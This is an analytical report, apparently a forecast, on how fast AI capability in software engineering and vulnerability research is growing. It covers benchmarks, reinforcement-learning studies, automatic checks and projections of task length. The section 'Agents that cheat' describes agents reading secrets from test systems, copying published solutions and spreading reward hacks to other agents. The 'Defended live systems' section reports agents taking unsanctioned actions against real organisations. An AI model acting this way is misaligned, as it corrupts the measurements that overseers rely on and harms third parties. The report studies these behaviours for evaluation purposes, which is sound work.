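OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Sound tasks could then contribute at most about 70 points to the 80.3% score, so at least ten points must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped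 the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Similar flaws would do more harm in training exercises than in a benchmark, because they would teach the model to exploit weak tests and avoid correct solutions that bad tests reject.

Scores are much lower on code that models are unlikely to have read. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' private code, and the best entrant, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. If Specific Labs divided its 640 attempts evenly among eight entrants and ten tasks, that score is 31 successes in 80 attempts. Ten tasks are too few for a precise figure, and the lower scores may be due more to the tasks' difficulty than to their privacy.

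*MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes an Epoch AI benchmark in which a model must rebuild whole programs without seeing their source code. Epoch AI also combines several tests into indexes for mathematics and software engineering, as it does for security. Both fields have automatic checks, but Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and scored only 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

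By November 2026, models were also completing very long machine-checked tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tests were becoming harder to measure as they grew. A flattening benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped working.

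### New abilities or sharper old ones

Training can raise a model's first-attempt score without enabling it to solve anything new. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never, so its first-attempt score rises from 5% to 60%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would solve about 99 of the problems, and the trained one would still solve 60.

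Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They compared models before and after training by the share of problems that each solved at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about nine percentage points more problems within 128 attempts before training than after. During one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

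In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The original model had reached the right answer to 25 very hard problems from one set, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. This is less of a concern for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but did not teach them new ways to reason.

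Their evidence came from fairly small models and mostly short training runs. Khatri and colleagues describe a longer run, ProRL, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for about 2,000 steps and found solution strategies beyond those it started with. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL produced lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaued on others.

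Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports steady gains, at the scale of a commercial model. Success within one attempt and within 16 attempts both rose throughout training, as did accuracy on tasks the model had not practised. Meta takes this as a sign that training did not narrow the model's range of reasoning. But 16 attempts are too few to confirm this, because in Yue and colleagues' tests the original model often needed far more to catch up with the trained one.

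Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised first-attempt success but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised both, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% within 1,024 attempts. The effect also depended on the training problems. On a set of programming-contest problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems changed the 1,024-attempt score in opposite directions.

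The total number of problems solved can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model failed on a larger number that the original model had solved, so the total fell.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests why, using an experiment with handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a small network to recognise digits from a set in which some digits were common and others rare. They then trained it further with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Further training on the common digits narrowed what the network could recognise in repeated attempts. Training on the rare ones widened it at first, but the network gradually forgot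 the common digits and the gain disappeared. A network that started from random settings did not narrow in this way. From this and from tests on language models, the researchers argue that hard problems extend a model's abilities most. In familiar fields such as mathematics, the model already solves many problems, so it has more to forget, and this forgetting can hide what it gains.

Researchers also disagree about what would count as a new ability. Cheng and colleagues sorted solutions by strategy and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But some of these strategies may have been rare before training rather than absent, since a strategy the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 72% of the time.

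Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training changes a model in nearly a straight line, mostly strengthening patterns that were already dominant early on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable at the start of training but clearly active by the end. Both findings can be true if training mostly strengthens existing patterns and occasionally creates a new one.

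Even pure sharpening can greatly improve performance on long tasks, because gains at each step multiply, as with the stages of AISI's simulated attacks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by making a model better at individual steps it can already solve. If training raised a model's success at each of five independent steps from 10% to 90%, its success on the whole task would rise from one attempt in 100,000 to 59%, which would look like a new ability to someone who tested only the whole task.

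The original model still sets a limit, because the algorithm can reinforce only what the model produces at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues got past this limit by training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, which widened the range of problems the weaker model could solve. This method cannot extend the abilities of the strongest model available.

### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how performance grows with the computing spent on this training. Their results fit the curve

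R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is its starting value, A is the ceiling, C is the computing spent, Cmid is the amount that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with Cmid at 1,000 GPU-hours and B at 2, would reach 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 2,000, 57.6% after 4,000 and 59.4% after 8,000. The first doubling adds 12 points, and the last adds less than two.

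Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A run that mixed mathematics and code also followed its predicted curves. These forecasts are for new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and success on other kinds of task is harder to predict.

The performance ceiling depends on both the training method and the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the training compute. A plateau in one model's performance therefore does not show that the next model will stop at the same level.

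It is also hard to tell early in a run whether the curve will flatten. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to approach it. For shorter runs, the paper therefore uses a simpler rule that each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules by fitting them to the first 200 steps of two runs and then continuing the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing. The two curves were almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone kept closer to the steady rule, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a levelling-off curve from a simplified model of a common training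 algorithm, which gives the pattern some theoretical support, but forecasters cannot use the theory to predict how high the next model's ceiling will be.

Even under the steady rule, equal gains require ever larger multiples of computing, as in Böhme and Falk's result for fuzzing. AI companies have so far been able to pay for those multiples because they started from a small base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. OpenAI increased the computing it used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for a model released that August.

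A company starting from DeepSeek's share could increase this spending 27-fold before it matched the cost of pretraining. Two tenfold increases would take it to almost four times that cost. Each further tenfold increase would require a nearly tenfold increase in the whole training budget, unless developers found more efficient methods.

Better pretraining can also make models more capable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models which predicted text better after pretraining also solved more problems after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A new generation with better pretraining can therefore outperform the last, even if the gains from reinforcement learning level off within each generation.

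## Where automatic checking speeds vulnerability research and where it stops

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and searches by thousands of agents at once both need an automatic way to check results. Security has excellent automatic checks for some kinds of flaw and almost none for others, so vulnerability research could progress much faster on the flaws that have good checks.

### Crashes and captured secrets

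Checking a crash or a captured flag takes almost no effort, and the result is rarely wrong. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 112 bugs Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers after testing Opus 4.6 were real. If 3% of such reports were false, there would be only about a 3% chance of all 112 being real, so the true share is probably lower. Heelan, who had no automatic check, got more than three false reports from o3 for every correct one. But o3 was an older model working without tools, so the lack of a check explains only part of the difference.

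Software can also check exploits. According to Anthropic, it scores all 16 abilities in Lee and Brumley's test of browser exploits, with no human or AI judge.

These checks show that a bug is real, but not whether it matters for security. People at Mozilla had to judge which of the 112 findings were vulnerabilities, and most were not.

If exact checks drive progress, successive models should improve faster on memory errors than on flaws that sanitizers cannot detect. CyberGym cannot be used to test this, because a fuzzer found every flaw in it.

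### More computing, more findings

Suppose an agent searches a program for vulnerabilities 1,000 times and writes a report each time, and 20 of the reports are right. A person who needs half an hour per report would spend 500 hours reading them all. If an automatic check first discards the 980 false reports, reading the rest takes ten hours. The search then costs little more than the computing, which a company can buy in almost any quantity.

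Anthropic's searches worked this way. Besides the thousand runs on OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues describe several hundred on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. They had not yet encountered a false positive among the memory errors. On AISI's simulated networks, agents also kept getting further with larger token budgets, although each equal gain needed ten times as much computing.

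The work after a discovery does not speed up in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that many maintainers already had to sort through more reports in the same limited time. More computing also produces more duplicate findings, because copies of one model tend to find the same flaws.

The effect would be easiest to measure if a company ran one model on one target at several budgets and published the number of distinct flaws found at each. OpenAI's kernel run gives only one budget for GPT-6 Cyber, so it can't show how many of the 948 exploits the model would have produced with half the money.

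### From coding to security

AI companies would train models to write code even if nobody cared about security, because customers pay for it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue, without measuring the effect, that this training also makes models better at finding and exploiting flaws, because those tasks also require understanding and writing code. They add that cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, so developers can train the relevant skills more easily than, say, those for laboratory work.

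The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview was not explicitly trained to find or exploit flaws and that these abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this statement, and it leaves open how much security material the model had read or encountered in ordinary coding exercises. AISI's doubling times for security and software tasks are nearly the same, which fits the claim. However, similar growth rates do not show that one skill caused the other, since better reasoning may have improved both.

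Some evidence also suggests that security and coding skills differ. *CyberGym* describes its results as complementary to those of SWE-bench, which tests ordinary software repairs, so a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. It found little overlap between the tasks that different models solved. If security skill were just coding skill, the models better at coding should have solved most of the tasks that weaker models solved, plus some others.

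OpenAI could separate the effects of general progress and security training with models it already has. Running GPT-6 Astra on the Linux kernel with the same pipeline and budget that GPT-6 Cyber had would show how much Cyber's extra security training added. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the older specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, would show whether a generation of general progress helps more than specialisation.

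### Archives of known flaws

Few fields have as many worked examples with known answers as vulnerability research. OSS-Fuzz has recorded thousands of fixed vulnerabilities, and CyberGym's tasks include the developers' fix and an input that triggers the flaw. Past security contests add hundreds more problems with solutions.

Two published projects trained models on security tasks. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and reports gains of up to 11.6 percentage points on three sets of contest problems. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) used models from three families and reports gains of up to 13.1 points on the same sets. These models were small, and the test problems resembled the training problems. The results show that training helps weak models in contests, but they don't show that it would help a leading model find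 new flaws in real software.

Better tools also add to the archives. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, counted 481 kernel CVEs in the first 24 days of July, or about 20 a day, up from seven or eight a day when the kernel's developers were fixing around 500 per release. Sultan judged that none of the 481 was an industry-wide emergency, so most of the growth came from flaws of limited importance.

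In principle this creates a loop, in which better models find more flaws and the extra examples help train better models. But the loop matters much only if finds rise almost in proportion to examples. Suppose instead that doubling the supply of examples let the next models find 10% more flaws. If another improvement, such as better pretraining, doubled the number of finds, the supply of examples would eventually double too and add 10%, which would then add about 1% more. The total gain would be about 2.2-fold instead of twofold, a difference a forecaster would hardly notice.

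None of these sources measures that relationship. Many kernel CVEs consist of a fix and a short description, with no input that triggers the flaw, so they are less useful as examples than OSS-Fuzz's records. If the loop were strong, models trained after the 2026 surge would improve most on the kinds of flaw that surged.

### Which flaws each check can confirm

Sanitizers can detect the overflow in the badge program, but not the flaw that lets a visitor get a staff badge by typing "staff", because the rule about who gets a staff badge is specific to that program.

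Wang, Görz and colleagues (2025), in *Anota*, compared existing sanitizers with a standard list of the 40 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. They classed 27 of the 40 as business-logic weaknesses, which depend on what a particular application is supposed to allow. For some of these, such as missing permission checks, nobody had proposed a sanitizer. For others, sanitizers existed but worked in only one programming language or relied on rules of thumb that an attacker could easily get around. Because the 27 are kinds of weakness, the share of individual vulnerabilities that sanitizers miss may not be two-thirds, and it is probably much lower in C programs, where memory errors are common.

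Researchers have also been slow to build security checks into their tools. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) examined 12 systems that adjust their tests in response to feedback and found that only two used a check designed for security. The others relied on general signals such as crashes and code coverage, which do not show when a login lets in the wrong person.

Part of this limit is temporary, because people can write the missing rules down. Wang and colleagues' tool lets developers add short notes to a program that state what it may do, and turns any violation into a crash that a fuzzer can detect. They reproduced 43 known vulnerabilities and found 22 new ones in Python projects. The slowdown averaged at most 10% in their most demanding tests. On several tasks in a study with students, 10 of 11 participants wrote rules that exposed the flaw.

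People still have to write the rules. Wang and colleagues also asked ten professional developers and security analysts how they looked for such flaws, and all ten relied on reading code by hand. All thought that spending an hour writing rules would be worthwhile, at least for important projects. An hour is a small effort for one project but a large one when repeated for every program in use, and developers cannot write rules they have not thought of.

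Some checks need only one rule for a whole class of programs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one for databases. Suppose a database lists visitors, some with no recorded age. A tester asks for everyone over 30, then everyone not over 30, then everyone whose age is missing. Each visitor must appear in exactly one of the three answers, so if the answers together differ from the full list, the database has a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. *SoK*, the review of browser attacks, reports that many researchers similarly compare the results of different runs to find vulnerabilities other than memory errors. *ToFu* (2026) uses 74 sanitizers to test the tools that AI models call. One can check whether a tool has opened a file outside its permitted folder.

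AI agents can also get past the limits of sanitizers by demonstrating what a flaw lets an attacker do. Techzine describes four Linux kernel flaws from 2026 as logic errors rather than memory errors. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) credits AI tools, including Claude Mythos, with discovering one of the four, which lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. A working exploit is enough to confirm such a flaw, as in OpenAI's kernel run.

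| Check | Flaws it can confirm | What people must supply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or sanitizer report | memory errors and other faults that are wrong in any program | a way to run the code | violations of a program's own rules |
| Comparison of results | wrong answers | a relation that must always hold | errors that affect both sides equally |
| Captured secret or full control | any flaw that leads to that result, including logic errors | a test machine with something to protect | real flaws that the agent cannot exploit |
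| Written rule | logic and permission flaws that break the rule | a rule for each program | anything the rule's author did not foresee |
| Human review | any flaw, in principle | expert time | whatever the reviewer overlooks |

Confirmed logic and permission flaws should become a larger share of what agents find if these newer checks are expanding the range of flaws agents can find. If the share stays small while total findings grow, agents are mostly finding flaws that the old checks can confirm.

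### Passing the check without being right

Even a suitable check can accept a wrong answer. In DARPA's 2025 contest and later tests, many patches stopped the crash without fixing the flaw. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar problem in a test where agents were supposed to exploit particular flaws in web servers. In at least 4.8% of all attempts, agents passed by crashing the server in some other way.

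An error rate of about 5% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how hard the problem is. If p is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With f at 5%, if a model is right half the time, 95% of its accepted answers are right. If it is right only 1% of the time, that share falls to 17%. Repeated attempts make this worse in practice, because people use them mainly on problems where p is small. A check that works well on today's routine tasks may therefore fail on the difficult ones that matter most for a forecast.

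Near-perfect checks, such as sanitizers for memory errors, largely avoid the problem, but it is much more serious for patches, severity ratings and permission flaws. A researcher could measure it by reviewing a sample of accepted answers at each difficulty level and checking whether the share of correct ones falls as difficulty rises.

### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes pass automatic checks by getting around the task instead of solving it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the secret directly from the test system. With the ordinary instructions, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Cheating inflated some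 models' scores as much as fivefold.

The strictest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the instructions sometimes increased cheating.

Earlier measurements were much lower. Hamin and Edelman found that agents cheated successfully in 0.3% of attempts at Cybench. CAISI's fuller account identifies only four cases in which an agent used a solution it found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI described its rates as lower bounds and tested mostly older models. Differences in internet access and tasks could also explain much of the gap, so the two figures are not enough to conclude that cheating has risen a hundredfold.

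AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested attempted to cheat on security tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI counted both successful and failed attempts. It reviews the records by hand and removes successful cheating from its published scores. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how much it cheated. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace reviewing their actions.

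Cheating rates also vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This gap suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, so they can probably reduce it.

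In large searches where agents share results, cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it, and 34% of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where the rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had seen no earlier work. These experiments tested cheating in general, so the rates may differ in a search for vulnerabilities.

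Cheating distorts the measured growth rate if the share of passes that involve it changes. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks without cheating and its successor solves 40%, while that share falls from 37% to 5%. The unaudited scores would be 32% and 42%, so a true doubling would look like an increase of about a third. If the share rose instead, the scores would overstate progress.

Real software offers fewer opportunities to cheat than a benchmark, because an undiscovered flaw has no published answer. Cheating is therefore a greater threat to measurement and training than to a search in which someone reruns every proof on a clean copy of the program.

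### Slow feedback on long tasks

A fuzzer gets a result for each input within milliseconds. An agent attacking a whole network may work for many hours before it gets a result, which is only pass or fail. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls finding a reliable way to reward partial success automatically the main open problem for this kind of reinforcement learning, and rewards become even rarer as tasks get harder.

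On AISI's hardest network, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics runs scored 8,192 answers per training step. At $168 each, that many attempts would cost about $1.4 million per step, or $275 million for 200 steps. If the steps ran one after another, the run would also take more than four months. These figures are an upper estimate, because a developer pays less than the public price for its own model and could use far fewer attempts. Even so, the cost and time make training directly on such long tasks much less practical than training on short exercises.

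So far, scores on long tasks show no sign that slow feedback is limiting the models. The models that solved AISI's hardest network may have learned the individual steps from shorter tasks. Slow feedback will have become a constraint if scores on short tasks keep rising while scores on long ones stall, even with large token budgets.

### When the easy flaws are gone

According to Carlini and colleagues, people have audited the most important software so often that almost all the trivial bugs in it are gone. With a fixed method, each further bug takes exponentially more effort to find, as Böhme and Falk observed with fuzzers. A forecast therefore depends on whether new models arrive fast enough to keep making hard flaws easy to find.

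Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that easy flaws lose their value once everyone can find them with the same public models, while each improvement in tools exposes a new set of difficult ones. As evidence, he cites the highest price that brokers pay for an exploit, which rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is between $7 million and $9 million today, doubling roughly every four years. But prices also depend on demand and on how well phone makers protect their products, and much of the rise came before AI agents could find such flaws. The figures show that the best exploits remain scarce, but not that AI has made them scarcer or easier to find.

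Vlcek's other evidence is more useful. AISLE finds that different search tools, run on the same code, produce lists of flaws that barely overlap. Ecologists use overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If one survey finds n1 animals, a second finds n2, and m animals appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

If two tools each found 20 flaws in a program, with two in common, the estimated total would be about 200, of which the tools had found only 38. The estimate is too high if the tools specialise in different kinds of flaw, and too low if both find mainly the easy ones. *CyberGym* found the same lack of overlap on known flaws, where four agent programs had similar success rates but often succeeded on different tasks.

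About six months after Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found, GPT-6 Cyber found dozens of other serious flaws in the browser. By contrast, Mythos Preview found almost nothing in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Small, heavily searched programs may therefore run short of detectable flaws long before browsers and operating systems do. If each new generation of models scores higher on other tests but finds fewer flaws in the same old code than the last, the supply of detectable flaws is shrinking.

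### Defended live systems

A researcher can crash a copy of Linux a million times without harming anyone, but nobody can safely do the same with a working bank network and the staff who defend it. Even a developer reckless enough to try this would get unreliable feedback, because an attacker may never learn why an attempt failed or whether the defenders noticed it.

Two incidents in 2026 showed that contact with live systems can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a security test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Willison quotes the technical report's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two tasks, none of them successful. In the other incident, models reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a by-product of the models' attempts to solve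 its security tests.

This limit hardly affects the search for flaws in software that anyone can copy. It applies mainly to attacks on organisations, where success requires avoiding detection, and to online services whose code only the company running them has. If agents excelled on undefended test networks but did much worse when people or automatic systems responded, that would be evidence of the limit. AISI's hardest network had no security staff, so its results cannot show whether this happens.

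### The dynamics ranked

The table ranks the dynamics by how sure a forecaster can be that each one exists, starting with the most certain. Several direct measurements support the top rows, while the bottom rows depend mostly on argument. The ranking does not reflect how large each effect will be.

| Dynamic | Effect on progress | Evidence | Temporary or lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, nearly exact checks for crashes and captured secrets | speeds | strong: no false reports among 112 | lasting |
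| Agents cheat on checks | slows, and distorts scores | strong: several separate measurements | mostly temporary, since rates differ widely between models |
| Answers can pass a check and be wrong | slows | strong for patches, moderate for attacks | lasting, though better checks reduce it |
| Sanitizers miss logic and permission flaws | slows | strong for sanitizers, weaker for agents that prove full control | temporary where people can state the rule, lasting elsewhere |
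| More computing yields more findings | speeds | strong, with shrinking returns | lasting, but ever more expensive |
| Coding gains carry over to security | speeds | moderate: one developer's statement and similar growth rates | lasts while coding improves |
| Well-tested code runs short of easy flaws | slows | moderate: clear for a fixed method, mixed across new models | temporary while methods improve, lasting for any one method |
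| Archives of known flaws provide training examples | speeds | moderate for small models in contests, weak for real software | lasting, with uncertain value for leading models |
| Long tasks give rare and slow feedback | slows | weak: sound in theory, but not visible in recent scores | probably temporary |
| Defended live systems give no safe feedback | slows attacks more than discovery | weak: mainly argument, with two incidents showing the danger | lasting |
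| New discoveries improve later models | speeds | weak: supply has grown, but its effect on training is unmeasured | unknown |

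## Estimates of the pace over the next two years

If task length keeps growing as it has since 2024, the best AI models will have a 50% time horizon on security tasks of about 100 hours in December 2027 (two and a half 40-hour weeks of expert work) and about 440 hours in December 2028 (11 weeks). These central estimates assume a budget of two million tokens per task. If the doubling time is longer or shorter, the 2027 figure could be anywhere from 56 to 440 hours.

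### Records that can support a growth rate

Estimating a growth rate requires several measurements of the same quantity on the same test. Task length best meets this requirement because AISI and Lyptus each ran a series of models on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed token budget.

Benchmarks that testers repeat on each new model can also give a rate of improvement until scores approach the ceiling, but the rate depends on how the testers ran each model. Anthropic first reported a score of 66.6% for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, whereas Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74%. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the share of unsolved tasks fell by half using the first figure, but by about a third using the later one.

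The cost of solving a fixed target may become the most useful measure once every attempt succeeds. AISI has published this cost for two models on its hardest network, which is too few to establish a trend. OpenAI's two runs on the Linux kernel are also too few.

DARPA's two contests and the companies' one-off searches show only what systems could do at the time. They don't establish a rate of progress, because the targets, budgets and standards of proof changed each time.

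### How the last two trends performed

AISI made its estimates of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out soon after, so they provide a test of those trends.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months later. By then, the horizon would have reached about 28 minutes if it had doubled every eight months, or about 40 minutes if it had doubled every 4.7 months.

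Mythos Preview did far better than either, completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. On the S-shaped curve with k equal to 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would have a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.25^6) of completing all six.

Because it completed all six of those tasks, the results suggest only a minimum for its horizon. A model needs a 61% chance of success on each task to have a 5% chance of completing all six. On the same curve, that success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about three. The table compares each trend with this minimum.

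| Trend | Predicted 80% horizon, April 2026 | Minimum ratio of actual to predicted | Minimum error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (8 months) | 28 minutes | 6.6 | 22 months too late |
| February 2026 (4.7 months) | 40 minutes | 4.6 | 10 months too late |

These figures are rough because they depend on the assumed steepness of the curve and on treating the six tasks as independent. Sonnet 4.5 was also not the best model at the time, so part of the error comes from a low starting point.

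A second check, Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, and possibly as many as 13. The result also depends on which version testers receive. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at security work as GPT-5.5, and only the April version was much better.

Either progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, or the rate itself rose. A single jump multiplies every later value by the same factor, whereas with a faster rate that factor grows each month. The security tests alone can't show which happened, but the causes of progress offer some evidence.

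### More agents and faster research

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. How much the added agent capacity helps vulnerability research depends on how people use it. A company that runs 4.6 times as many copies of the same agent on the same code has doubled the number of copies about 2.2 times. If agents follow Böhme and Falk's law for fuzzers, each doubling finds only the same number of additional flaws.

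Giving each agent a larger token budget could help more. In the Lyptus study, five times as many tokens lengthened the horizon 3.4 times. By the same relation, 4.6 times as many would lengthen it about 3.2 times. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, better models multiply the horizon by 4.3 a year. Combined with the larger budget, they would multiply it by nearly 14 a year, which is a doubling every 3.2 months.

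This is close to an upper limit, because security work has to share the new capacity with other uses. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

AI may also be speeding up the development of better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speedup.

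The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models are the main published evidence against that reading.

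Even if general AI progress is now twice as fast, the doubling time for task length may not have halved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its general index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, but growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40% that October. If the two accelerations differed by a similar proportion this time, a doubling time of 5.7 months would fall to about four months instead of 2.85.

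The faster pace may also be hard to sustain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods are coming faster, they must come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

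rate of new methods = √(labour × experiment computing)

With the same amount of computing power, producing two to three times as many new methods would take four to nine times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times as much labour today. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

AI's help must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks it could grow fast enough to compound, and notes that a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a forecast for 2028 depends on this growth lasting two years.

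### Task length in December 2027 and December 2028

The projection starts from GPT-5.3 Codex, which had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours in February 2026 with two million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Growth at 5.7 months per doubling raises this to 10.5 hours by December 2026. If the field has kept Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend, the December figure is about 24 hours.

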